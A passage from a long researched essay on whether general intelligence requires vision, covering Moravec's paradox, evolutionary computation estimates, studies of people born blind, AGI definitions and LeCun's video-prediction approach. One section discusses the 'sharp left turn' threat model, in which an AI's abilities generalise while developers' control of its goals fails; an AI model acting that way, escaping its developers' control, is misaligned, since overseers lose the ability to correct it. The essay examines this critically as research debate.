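The roboticist Hans Moravec made a related argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could play checkers or take intelligence tests about as well as adults, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, which has been improving perception and movement for up to a billion years, so people do these things superbly without noticing the difficulty. Abstract thought, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in his view it seems hard only because people are not yet good at it.

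Moravec's explanation fits badly with the Cambrian argument that AI should repeat the history of animals, with sight coming first and leading to intelligence. If Moravec is right, engineers should find abstract reasoning easier than sight, and could well build machines that reason before building ones that see and move well.

A skill's age alone cannot make it hard to engineer. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, gives communication as a counterexample, since animals have communicated for a very long time but computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that a skill is likely to be hard to reproduce only if it is old, natural selection has strongly favoured improving it, and there was room for improvement, because extra time doesn't help once a design is as good as it can be. Perception and movement meet these conditions, but in his view communication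 does not, because a good communicator gains little in a species whose other members communicate badly.

Erdil uses the differences between people as a rough measure of how strongly selection has acted on a skill. If selection has favoured a skill for a long time, nearly everyone should be good at it. People vary enormously in mathematical ability, which suggests that selection for it has been weak. He therefore expected AI to take over much of mathematics, research and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. He has been right so far about mathematics, where AI systems had solved many well-known open problems by late 2026.

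Erdil also points out that the size of the genome limits how much of our ability to see we can inherit. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes, but the whole genome holds less than one gigabyte of information. Genes therefore cannot contain a record of what our ancestors saw. They can specify the brain's general layout, the way it learns and some basic instincts, but each person has to learn the rest. This does not refute Moravec, because a good way of learning to see could be short enough to fit in the genome and still be very hard to find.

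*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, makes the more basic objection that nobody has tested the supposed pattern on a fair sample of tasks. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for people and machines, and predicting which songs will be hits is hard for both, but AI researchers find neither kind of task interesting. They concentrate on tasks that are easy only for people or only for machines, which makes it seem that whatever is easy for one is hard for the other.

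The essay also notes that computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. Programs matched people at labelling photographs several years before they could hold a fluent conversation, even though sight is far older than language. Defenders of Moravec can reasonably answer that labelling is only a small part of what animals do with their eyes. But if they reclassify every visual task as easy once machines can do it, they can no longer use the age of a skill to predict how hard it will be for machines.

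Ranking skills' difficulty by how often they evolved gives the opposite order to ranking it by their age. Eyes evolved in many separate lineages, whereas full human language appeared once. A skill that evolves repeatedly is presumably not very hard to evolve, while one that appears only once in billions of years may have required extraordinary luck. On this reasoning, language should be harder than sight.

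This ranking is no more reliable than Li's. Eyes did not evolve fully independently. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, they all use opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, such as PAX6, inherited from a common ancestor. The repeated evolution of eyes would not show whether those ingredients were hard to evolve. Language may also be unique for reasons other than difficulty. The first species with human-level intelligence is likely to occupy the niche a second would need, and may drive its closest competitors to extinction. Humans are the only surviving species of their lineage since it split from that of chimpanzees.

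Both rankings also assume that what was hard for evolution is hard for engineers. No animal rolls on wheels, yet people have built them for thousands of years. Engineers also use different materials. Li says in the same talk that the internet holds a great deal of language data, while data for spatial intelligence is much harder to obtain. She adds that language is a one-dimensional sequence, whereas a machine that learns from images has to recover a third dimension. These are better reasons to expect spatial intelligence to be hard than how long ago vision evolved.

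### What our own existence shows

Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both defended versions of a more general argument, that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence since unguided evolution did. This argument doesn't require AI to develop in the same order as animals did, so it could be sound even if the Cambrian analogy fails.

Shulman and Bostrom identify a problem with using our own existence as evidence of how hard it was for human-level intelligence to evolve. Whether such intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks the question will live on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, in which the need for an observer limits what evidence can be observed.

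Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this effect. The self-sampling assumption is that observers should reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers of some kind. The self-indication assumption is the further claim that a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates 10 people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On the self-sampling assumption, this was certain after heads and had a 1 percent chance after tails, so the probability of heads is

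0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101.

On the self-indication assumption, you should have begun by thinking tails 100 times more likely than heads, because tails creates 100 times more people. Learning your room number then cancels this out, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be many more observers like us. This holds almost regardless of what biologists find. Many philosophers distrust the assumption because it also implies that anyone who thinks the universe might contain infinitely many observers like them should be certain that it does.

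On the self-sampling assumption, our own evolution is weak evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, but other evidence still counts. Suppose that on one theory echolocation evolves on every planet like ours, and on another it evolves on 1 percent of them. Finding echolocating bats on Earth multiplies the odds of the first theory relative to the second by 100, because people would exist whether or not bats could echolocate. By the same reasoning, intelligence outside our own line of ancestry is better evidence than our own. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use, although their last common ancestor with people was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants, which split from our line about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also became unusually intelligent.

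*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes intelligent animals such as octopuses and crows as unbiased evidence. That is slightly too strong, because they all inherited nerve cells from an ancestor they share with us. If nerve cells were extraordinarily hard to evolve, every intelligent animal on Earth would be a product of the same lucky event. The brains of octopuses and crows may also work in ways that cannot develop further into human-level intelligence, just as a chess program cannot be developed into a scientist. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that convergent evolution rules out some of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, especially between the first simple nervous systems and brains like a crow's.

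The same selection effect makes the time a step took a poor guide to its difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson. People try to pick five locks by trial and error within an hour. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear only from those who open all five in time. In a typical success, the three hardest locks take about the same time, perhaps a quarter to a third of an hour each. Even a lock that would take a million years on average would look no different, because anyone who took longer than an hour is missing from the sample. If some steps towards human intelligence were hard in this sense, we can learn almost nothing about which was hardest from the time each took on Earth.

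Timing can still limit the number of such steps. In the simplest model, the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. People appeared after about 80 percent of the period in which Earth can support life. With seven hard steps, intelligence would appear this early on about 21 percent (0.8⁷) of the planets where it evolves at all. With a hundred steps, the figure would be about two in ten billion, so hundreds of hard steps are very unlikely. The model also implies that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. That step could be language, which is another reason not to take its short history as a sign that it was easy to evolve.

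### Estimating evolution's computation

Forecasters have also used evolution to estimate how much computation AI might need. Shulman and Bostrom asked how much would be needed to simulate every nervous system in the history of life. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which gives 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating one neuron for a second takes about one operation in the crudest models and about 10¹⁰ in the most detailed.

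To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than nature. It would therefore need between

10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ and 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴

operations per second. (Their published range starts lower, at 10³¹, which their stated inputs do not seem to give.) The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. With computers becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, even the lower of these two figures was about 120 years away. Better search methods could reduce the requirement, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

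Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a similar estimate in a well-known forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) compared several biological estimates of the computation needed to train such a system with projections of computer prices, spending and improvements in algorithms. Cotra's median estimate was that the training would become affordable in 2052, within a range of 2036 to 2100.

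The largest of her estimates, known as the evolution anchor, multiplies the computation that all nervous systems perform each second by the time since the first neurons evolved. The result is about 10⁴¹ operations. The insect estimate gives nearly the same number if each neuron counts as one operation per second, because a billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²⁵ × 3 × 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10⁴¹.

The anchor works best as a loose upper limit. If unguided evolution produced human intelligence with 10⁴¹ operations, engineers should not need more, since at worst they could imitate evolution. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends Cotra's whole method on these grounds, though he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of it.

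Even the upper limit is uncertain, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings and ignores the selection effect. If only one planet in a million produces human-level intelligence, engineers who imitated evolution would need to simulate about a million planets to expect one success, which would raise the limit to 10⁴⁷. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* makes a much smaller correction. It uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, to suggest an upper limit of 1.79 × 10⁴⁰, less than six times lower than Cotra's figure.

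AI has since advanced using far less computation than the evolution anchor. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in about the first 30 years of life, and he wrote in 2024 that leading AI systems already used at least as much in training. Even a training run a hundred times larger than the top of that range would use only a hundred-trillionth of the anchor's 10⁴¹ operations. Success with so little computation would be consistent with the anchor as an upper limit, but would show that it was of little help in predicting the date. The anchor also has no special connection with sight, since it counts every neuron in the same way, whether or not it is used for vision.

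### Where the learning takes place

Some AI researchers expect a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while its developers' methods for controlling its goals stop working. They often cite the rise of human civilisation as a precedent, because our ancestors' brains changed slowly but human abilities then grew very quickly.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that this explosion had a cause that AI development lacks. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and its offspring inherit only its genes. People got around this through culture, which lets each generation teach the next. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn is passed on, culture would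 advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

Pope thinks AI has no comparable store of wasted learning to release. Developers put most of their computation into training one large network, which keeps what it learns at every step, rather than training billions of networks, deleting them all and keeping only a slight change to the design. He compares the appeal to evolution with worrying that cars may explode because one manufacturer's cars did, after it fitted them with landmines instead of hubcaps. Other manufacturers can ignore the example because they know the landmines caused the explosions and don't fit them.

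Pope's objection also applies to the Cambrian analogy, although he was not writing about eyes. An animal lineage had to evolve its eyes, and the nerves and behaviour to use them, over many generations. Developers can connect a camera to a neural network in one design change, and the network can learn to use the images during one training run. So there is no reason to expect AI progress to repeat the pace or order of events in the Cambrian.

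Critics have questioned both Pope's biology and the scope of his conclusion. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* argues that his post, which won first prize in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, misleads readers about evolutionary history. It mainly disputes his claim that other animals pass on information only through their genes. Young songbirds, for instance, learn songs from adults. This weakens Pope's sharp contrast between humans and other animals, but human culture still accumulates far more information. His conclusion that forecasters should not refer to evolution at all is harder to defend. Explaining one event in human history does not make all other evidence from evolution irrelevant. Estimates of the computation evolution used, for example, do not depend on that explanation.

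The strongest reply comes from Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He agrees that evolution is a poor model for AI development. He compares the human genome with the code that sets up a learning program, and a person's lifetime with the training run. But he thinks Pope explains only part of human progress, because people must also pick out good ideas and keep building on them, as well as passing them on quickly. Mathematicians shut in a building with pens and paper, for example, will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new information. Byrnes argued that publicly available AI systems could not yet do this to any significant degree, and that systems which could do it in every field might advance far beyond human knowledge. He expected this change to happen more gradually than in a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years.

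Pope had allowed for other kinds of rapid progress, such as AI systems doing much of the research on AI or seeking out useful new data. Byrnes thinks the emphasis on data is a mistake. He writes that new evidence is the fuel for discovery, but judgement is "the engine and steering wheel", because it determines which evidence to look for and what to conclude from it. Cameras would give AI systems much more evidence about the world, but if Byrnes is right, that evidence alone would not give them the judgement to learn much from it.

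## General intelligence without sight

General intelligence might require vision even if cameras alone would not give AI systems good judgement. Li claims only that spatial intelligence is necessary for general intelligence. The most direct evidence on whether a mind needs sight comes from people blind from birth.

### What people born blind know about the visible world

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could teach a blind person what colour is. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) recounts his argument that a blind person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow, yet believe that "yellow" described how the flower feels.

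Young blind children know more than Locke expected. Landau and Gleitman (1984), in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, followed three blind children from about 18 months to five years. After a mild delay, their speech developed normally. The researchers then tested what one of the children, a three-year-old, understood by "look" and "touch", and compared her with four blindfolded sighted children. When the sighted children heard "look", they turned their covered eyes towards the object. The blind child kept her head still and ran her hands over it. When she heard "touch", she only tapped or banged it. If the researchers asked her to touch a table but not look at it, she banged it. When they said she could now look, she explored its surfaces.

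In a 1985 book, Landau and Gleitman reported that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that colours belong to physical objects and that only eyes can detect them. By the age of three, she already knew that other people's looking worked differently from her own. She put an object in her mother's hand to let her touch it, but usually held it up at a distance to let her see it. She turned round to show the back of her trousers, and she hid things by standing in front of them.

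Landau and Gleitman think grammar helped the child learn these words. In 15 hours of recordings, her mother used almost every common verb when some object was within the child's reach, so the child could not have told "look" from "put" or "play" by the situation alone. But her mother also said things like "Let's see if Granny's home", where "put" would be ungrammatical. A verb that takes a whole clause in this way is likely to be about perceiving or knowing something.

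Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to “sparkle” than meets the eye*, tested what adults blind from birth know about verbs of looking and light. They asked 25 blind and 22 sighted people to rate how similar 2,041 pairs of verbs were, on a scale from 1 to 7, and compared each group's ratings with those of another 266 sighted people. For verbs of looking, such as "peek" and "stare", the correlation was 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group, where 1 means that two groups rank the pairs identically. For verbs of light, such as "glow" and "sparkle", it was 0.93 for the blind group and 0.91 for the sighted group. Blind participants distinguished between verbs for quick and long looks, and between verbs for steady and flickering light.

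Bedny and colleagues doubt that the blind participants merely knew which words tend to occur together, partly because blind and sighted people use the same brain regions when they draw inferences from sentences about seeing. A sceptic could also say that language models have only learned which words tend to occur together, and that objection is harder to answer.

Blind people's knowledge of how particular things look is less complete. Kim and colleagues gave 20 blind and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

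Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. If they relied mainly on remembered descriptions, colour should have been the easiest feature to learn, because sighted participants described the piles they sorted by colour in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, whereas their descriptions of shape were long and varied. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65 percent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 percent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. But the same reasoning led 55 percent of them to say, correctly, that sharks have scales. Only a fifth of the sighted participants said so, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

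Blind people can extend this kind of inference to things they have never come across. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a later study in which they reasoned about the colours of new objects from the objects' category, much as sighted people did. Differences in detail remain, and *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that they are largest for animals. These differences are expected gaps in knowledge about appearance and don't indicate weaker reasoning. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (2024), a review, calls the effect of sensory experience on concepts modest.

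### Space through touch and movement

Li's claim is about spatial intelligence, so the spatial abilities of blind people matter more to it than their vocabulary. In *Spatial knowledge in a young blind child*, Landau, Spelke and Gleitman (1984) tested Kelli, a 31-month-old who had lost her sight soon after birth. They brought her into an unfamiliar 8-by-10-foot playroom where her mother, some pillows, a table and a basket of toys were in different places. An experimenter walked her from her mother to each of the other three landmarks and back, twice. Then they asked her to go straight from one landmark to another along routes she had never walked, such as from the table to the basket.

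Kelli knew two sides of a triangle and had to work out the direction of the third, so remembering her earlier movements would not have been enough. Her first steps turned her towards the goal in 11 of 12 trials, and in 8 she ended up within the 40-degree sector that contained it. Guessing would have put her there only once or twice. Further experiments ruled out sounds from the objects, hints from the experimenter and echolocation as explanations, and blindfolded sighted children did about as well. Kelli could also use a simple map. Although this is a study of one child, her success is enough to show that spatial reasoning can develop without sight.

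Mathematics is a harder test of Li's suggestion that spatial intelligence drives even abstract thought, since many mathematicians report thinking in images. *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) lists several blind mathematicians. Nicholas Saunderson went blind in his first year of life and became Lucasian professor at Cambridge. The geometer Bernard Morin was the first to construct a way of turning a sphere inside out.

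Amalric and colleagues scanned the brains of three blind mathematicians while they judged spoken statements, and compared them with 15 sighted mathematicians. One of the three had been blind from birth, and the other two had lost their sight by the ages of 10 and 11. As a group, the blind mathematicians used much the same network of brain regions for mathematics as the sighted ones. They also showed additional activity in the occipital cortex, which processes vision in sighted people. On simple statements, both groups averaged 78.6 percent correct. On the geometrical ones, the blind mathematicians scored 100, 87.5 and 83.3 percent, and the sighted group averaged 79.9.

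The man blind from birth judged 44.4 percent of the advanced statements correctly, compared with 63 percent for the sighted group. His training may explain the result as well as his blindness does, because his doctorate was in a branch of logic close to computer science and the questions ranged over algebra, analysis, topology and geometry. The other two blind mathematicians had years of sight in childhood, so Saunderson and others before Morin are a useful addition to this very small sample. Saunderson in particular had little early visual experience.

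### Individuals, ancestors and other senses

Li can accept all of this. Blind people learn about space by reaching, walking and handling objects, and her own definition of sensing includes touch. They also have human brains, which evolved in ancestors who could see. Some of the brain's organisation develops without visual experience. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that when people born blind felt 3D-printed faces in a scanner, part of the fusiform gyrus, the region that responds to faces in sighted people, responded selectively to these faces. According to *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, people born blind also have brain networks specialised for living things, even though they judge the similarity of birds differently from sighted people.

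These regions may be inherited from sighted ancestors, but a specialised region need not have evolved for its function, as the patch of cortex that responds to written words shows. A face region could similarly form from general-purpose cortex in anyone who sees or touches faces enough.

The claim that intelligence requires vision can mean three things. The first is that every intelligent individual must see, which blind people disprove. The second is that intelligence can arise only in a lineage with sighted ancestors. Evidence from blind people cannot test this, because they all have sighted ancestors, as do bats and dolphins. The third and most modest is that intelligence requires some way of learning about space, and touch, movement or echoes would serve as well as light. Everything known about blind people is compatible with this third claim.

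The claim about ancestors is hard to apply to machines, which have none. An engineer could copy whatever evolution produced in sighted animals without repeating the process. But a language model has something similar to sighted ancestors, since sighted people wrote most of the text it learns from. If a model trained only on text could reason as well as a person, it would prove that an intelligent system need not see, but not that sight had played no part in its making.

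### What text carries about the visible world

A language model often has to use facts about space to predict text well. Suppose a passage says that the library is two streets north of the station and the café is two streets east of the library, then begins to describe the direct way from the station to the café. The next word is probably "northeast". A model could memorise this passage but not every possible arrangement of streets and buildings, so it will predict better across many such passages if it combines the two directions, as Kelli did in the playroom. Textbooks, lists of coordinates and programs that draw shapes give a model more practice of this kind.

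Text also contains a great deal about colour. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Having many colours helped one object in each pair do its job, but not the other.

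| Groups compared | All 60 objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two sighted samples | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and blind | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The figures are correlations, and the last one is too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 and people gave more colours to the same kinds of object, so text must contain much of the relevant information, but GPT-4 matched people less closely than they matched one another. On the finer comparison within pairs, it was closer to the blind participants than to the sighted ones, which makes sense if GPT-4 and the blind participants both learned about colour from language.

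GPT-4's explanations are less informative. It justified its answer about instruction manuals by citing "most I've seen". It was probably repeating the way sighted people talk, so its stated reasons are poor evidence of how it reached the number. It also may not have been trained only on text, because OpenAI introduced GPT-4 as a model that could accept images.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) directly studies how text contributes to vision. Developers often build a model that understands images by training a language model on text alone, connecting it to a program that converts images into a form it can process, then training the combined system on examples with pictures. The researchers varied the text in the first stage and measured how well the finished systems handled images. They ran more than 100 controlled experiments on models of five sizes, using 500,000 hours of processor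 time.

They found that training on text gives a model two separate advantages with images, one in perception and one in reasoning. The reasoning advantage came mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing. It grew as the models saw more of this material, and it carried over to visual problems in general. This is a problem for the strong reading of Li's claim, that spatial intelligence is the scaffolding for abstract thought. In these systems, training on abstract text came first and made them better at reasoning about pictures. Spatial skills may still help with abstract thought, but the result shows that the order Li describes is not the only possible one.

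To find out whether images improve abstract reasoning, researchers would need to train two models of the same size on the same text, give one of them images as well, and compare the two on problems without pictures. One difficulty is that the model with images would also get more training overall. If the researchers cut its text to compensate, it might do worse because it was trained on less text. A convincing study would report results for both versions. *Learning to See Before Seeing* addresses the opposite question, how training on text affects vision, so it cannot settle this one.

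### Mathematics from systems built on language models

Without such a study, the achievements of systems built on language models are the best evidence of how far their abstract reasoning can go. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic published on 2 December 2026.

The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a space with complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions greater than one, every linear operator maps at least one line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where distances and angles still make sense. They asked whether every operator that stretches points by at most some fixed factor maps some closed subspace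 into itself, other than the origin alone or the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent check of the proof. The auditors rebuilt the version written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and three separate checking programs accepted it. They also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, since mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader class called Banach spaces.

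Less than two weeks earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic said he had solved another famous problem with Claude's help, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). That case is weaker evidence of what a model can do without human intuition, because Claude was working with a person who presumably could see.

Nobody can picture a space with infinitely many dimensions, and a computer can check the proof without picturing anything. But mathematicians often find proofs about such spaces by thinking about two or three dimensions, and the audit's explanation for children uses a grid, a ruler and flat slices. Claude may have relied on something comparable.

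If it did, it may not have learned this from text, because developers usually train frontier models on images too. The mathematical results therefore don't cleanly test the claim that vision is necessary, but together with the blind mathematicians they make the strong reading of that claim harder to defend. Saunderson had no useful visual experience but had touch and a human brain, while Claude has no body or inherited brain but has probably processed many images. A defender of the claim has to explain the two cases differently, by saying that touch gave Saunderson what images gave Claude. That is possible, but it concedes that something else can replace vision.

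Li could also answer that proving theorems is only a small part of intelligence. A system might do research-level mathematics and still be unable to judge whether a sofa will fit through a door. Whether such a system counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition.

### Definitions that include vision

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities according to how people's scores on many tests vary together. The test covers ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Each is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27, with no points for visual processing, while GPT-5 scored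 57, including 4 for visual processing.

A system that was perfect at everything except visual processing would seem to score

9 × 10 + 0 = 90.

Its real score would be lower, because visual tasks also appear under other headings. The working memory section includes recalling images and answering questions about a long video, and the long-term storage section includes remembering films and the layout of designs. So on this definition a system without sight cannot be an AGI, however well it reasons.

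A well-educated adult who was born blind would also get no points for visual processing and would score below 100. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the test for machines, and they could reply that they meant a typical adult. But their informal definition requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, and Saunderson was one. Their scoring therefore makes vision necessary, although the definition does not. They also deliberately leave out touch and physical skill, so the test gives no direct credit for the senses through which blind people learn about space.

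Because every ability has equal weight in the score, a system with no vision loses the same 10 points as one with no long-term storage. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to this equal weighting and asks whether a system that can't retain anything new could be called generally intelligent. The evidence on blindness supports weighting abilities differently. Blind people learn throughout their lives and can enter almost any intellectual profession, which would be hard for a person unable to form new memories.

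*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes how the scores combine. Plain averaging lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. The paper uses a family of averages,

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p),

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities and p determines how much a low score matters. With p = 1 this is the plain average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes a low score even more. For a system that scores 100 percent on the other nine abilities, the results are as follows.

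| Score for vision | Plain average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 94 | 91 | 87 |
| 10 percent | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 0 percent | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The same sightless system scores 90 or 0 depending on how the scoring penalises gaps, which has nothing to do with how well the system thinks. The paper's reason for penalising gaps is that in people an extreme deficiency in one area usually causes serious impairment. That is a good reason to penalise a lack of memory but a bad reason to penalise a lack of sight, at least as far as reasoning is concerned.

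*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of AGI definitions. It points out that a definition like Hendrycks and colleagues' requires parity across the whole profile of abilities, so a system with even one lasting gap fails. A looser definition, which requires only a wide range of abilities, allows gaps. Blind people clearly meet it, and a machine without sight could too.

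Other definitions are based on work instead of abilities. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not measuring. On the economic definition, the need for vision depends on how much valuable work a system can do through text and sound. If that share is more than half, a system that outperformed people at all of it would qualify without processing an image. Otherwise, the system would also need to do some of the work that people do by sight, such as driving, surgery or repairing cars. Laser rangefinders and touch sensors could replace cameras for part of that work, which would then require spatial intelligence but not vision.

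The share can also change. If AI makes written work very cheap, jobs that involve handling physical objects may account for more of the economy's value. A sightless system that once met the economic definition could then stop meeting it, even though its abilities had not changed.

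## Learning general intelligence from images and video

General intelligence may not require sight, but learning from images and video could be a practical way to reach it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has pursued this route for well over a decade. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says he focused on video because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". He hoped that a system that learned to predict what happens next in a video would have to work out that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently.

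### How much data a child sees

LeCun's best-known argument compares what a child sees with what a language model reads. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, all the text on the internet adds up to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. A small child has received about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models could get from text.

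LeCun gave different figures in an earlier interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, where he said the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second and a language model is trained on 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. By those figures, a child had seen about fifty times as much data as the model was trained on, whereas by his later figures the two amounts are about equal. Some estimates of the optic nerves' capacity are lower still, at 1 to 10 megabits a second, which would reduce the child's total to between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes.

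The number of bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 150 megabytes a second, but streaming services send it in less than one because most of each frame repeats the frame before. The retina removes some of this repetition before the signal reaches the optic nerve. Even so, a child who looks at a bedroom wall for an hour learns little from the second half-hour. LeCun could correctly reply that a model needs repetition, since it can learn to predict a hidden part of a scene only if the rest of the scene contains information about it. But that repetition still keeps the raw total from showing how much the child learns.

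Text can also express a great deal in a few bytes. Newton's law of gravitation fits in about ten characters, and people had watched things fall for thousands of years before anyone wrote the law down.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2025 that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and each letter of English carries about one bit because the earlier letters make it easy to guess. At that rate, 16,000 hours of behaviour come to 72 megabytes, over a million times less than LeCun's figure. But this rate measures what people do from moment to moment, and a child's brain may use far more visual data to learn how to see. The amount that matters could lie almost anywhere between the two numbers. Children born blind learn to reason without any of this visual data, so most of it cannot be essential to intelligence.

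### Predicting frames or summaries

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and it can assign a probability to every possible piece because there are only about 100,000. There are far more possible video frames. Even a tiny grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, could look 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different ways, a number with more than 24,000 digits. LeCun says nobody knows how to represent a useful probability distribution over all possible frames.

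If a model has to make a single prediction when several outcomes are possible, it produces a blurred average of them. This happens, for example, when a camera pans across a room and the earlier frames don't determine what will come into view.

Most current video generators avoid this blur with diffusion. In training, a program adds random noise to real videos, and a neural network learns to remove it a little at a time. To make a new video, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, usually following a written instruction. Different noise leads to different videos, so the network produces one plausible room instead of an average of them all. LeCun's other objection still applies, because a generator has to fill in every blade of grass, although nobody can predict such details and a plan rarely depends on them.

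His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the video instead of the video itself. One network, the encoder, turns a video into a set of numbers. A second network, the predictor, receives the encoder's summary of a video with some parts hidden, and guesses the summary of the hidden parts. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error

‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁,

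where x is the video with parts hidden, y is the complete video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. E′ is a copy of the encoder that changes slowly, as a running average of its recent versions. Without a precaution like this, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving the same summary of every video.

LeCun compares the method with the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume and temperature without using the positions of individual molecules. He thinks choosing what to ignore is fundamental to both science and intelligence. But he concedes that learning from video has turned out "much harder" than learning from text, and that he did not expect simple prediction to work so well for language.

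### A robot arm that learned mostly from video

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested the approach at Meta, where LeCun then worked. They collected over a million hours of internet video and added the million images of a standard ImageNet training set, showing each image to the model as a short, motionless video. The internet video alone is more than sixty times as long as the time a four-year-old has spent awake. If hours of watching mattered most, the model should understand the physical world far better than a child does.

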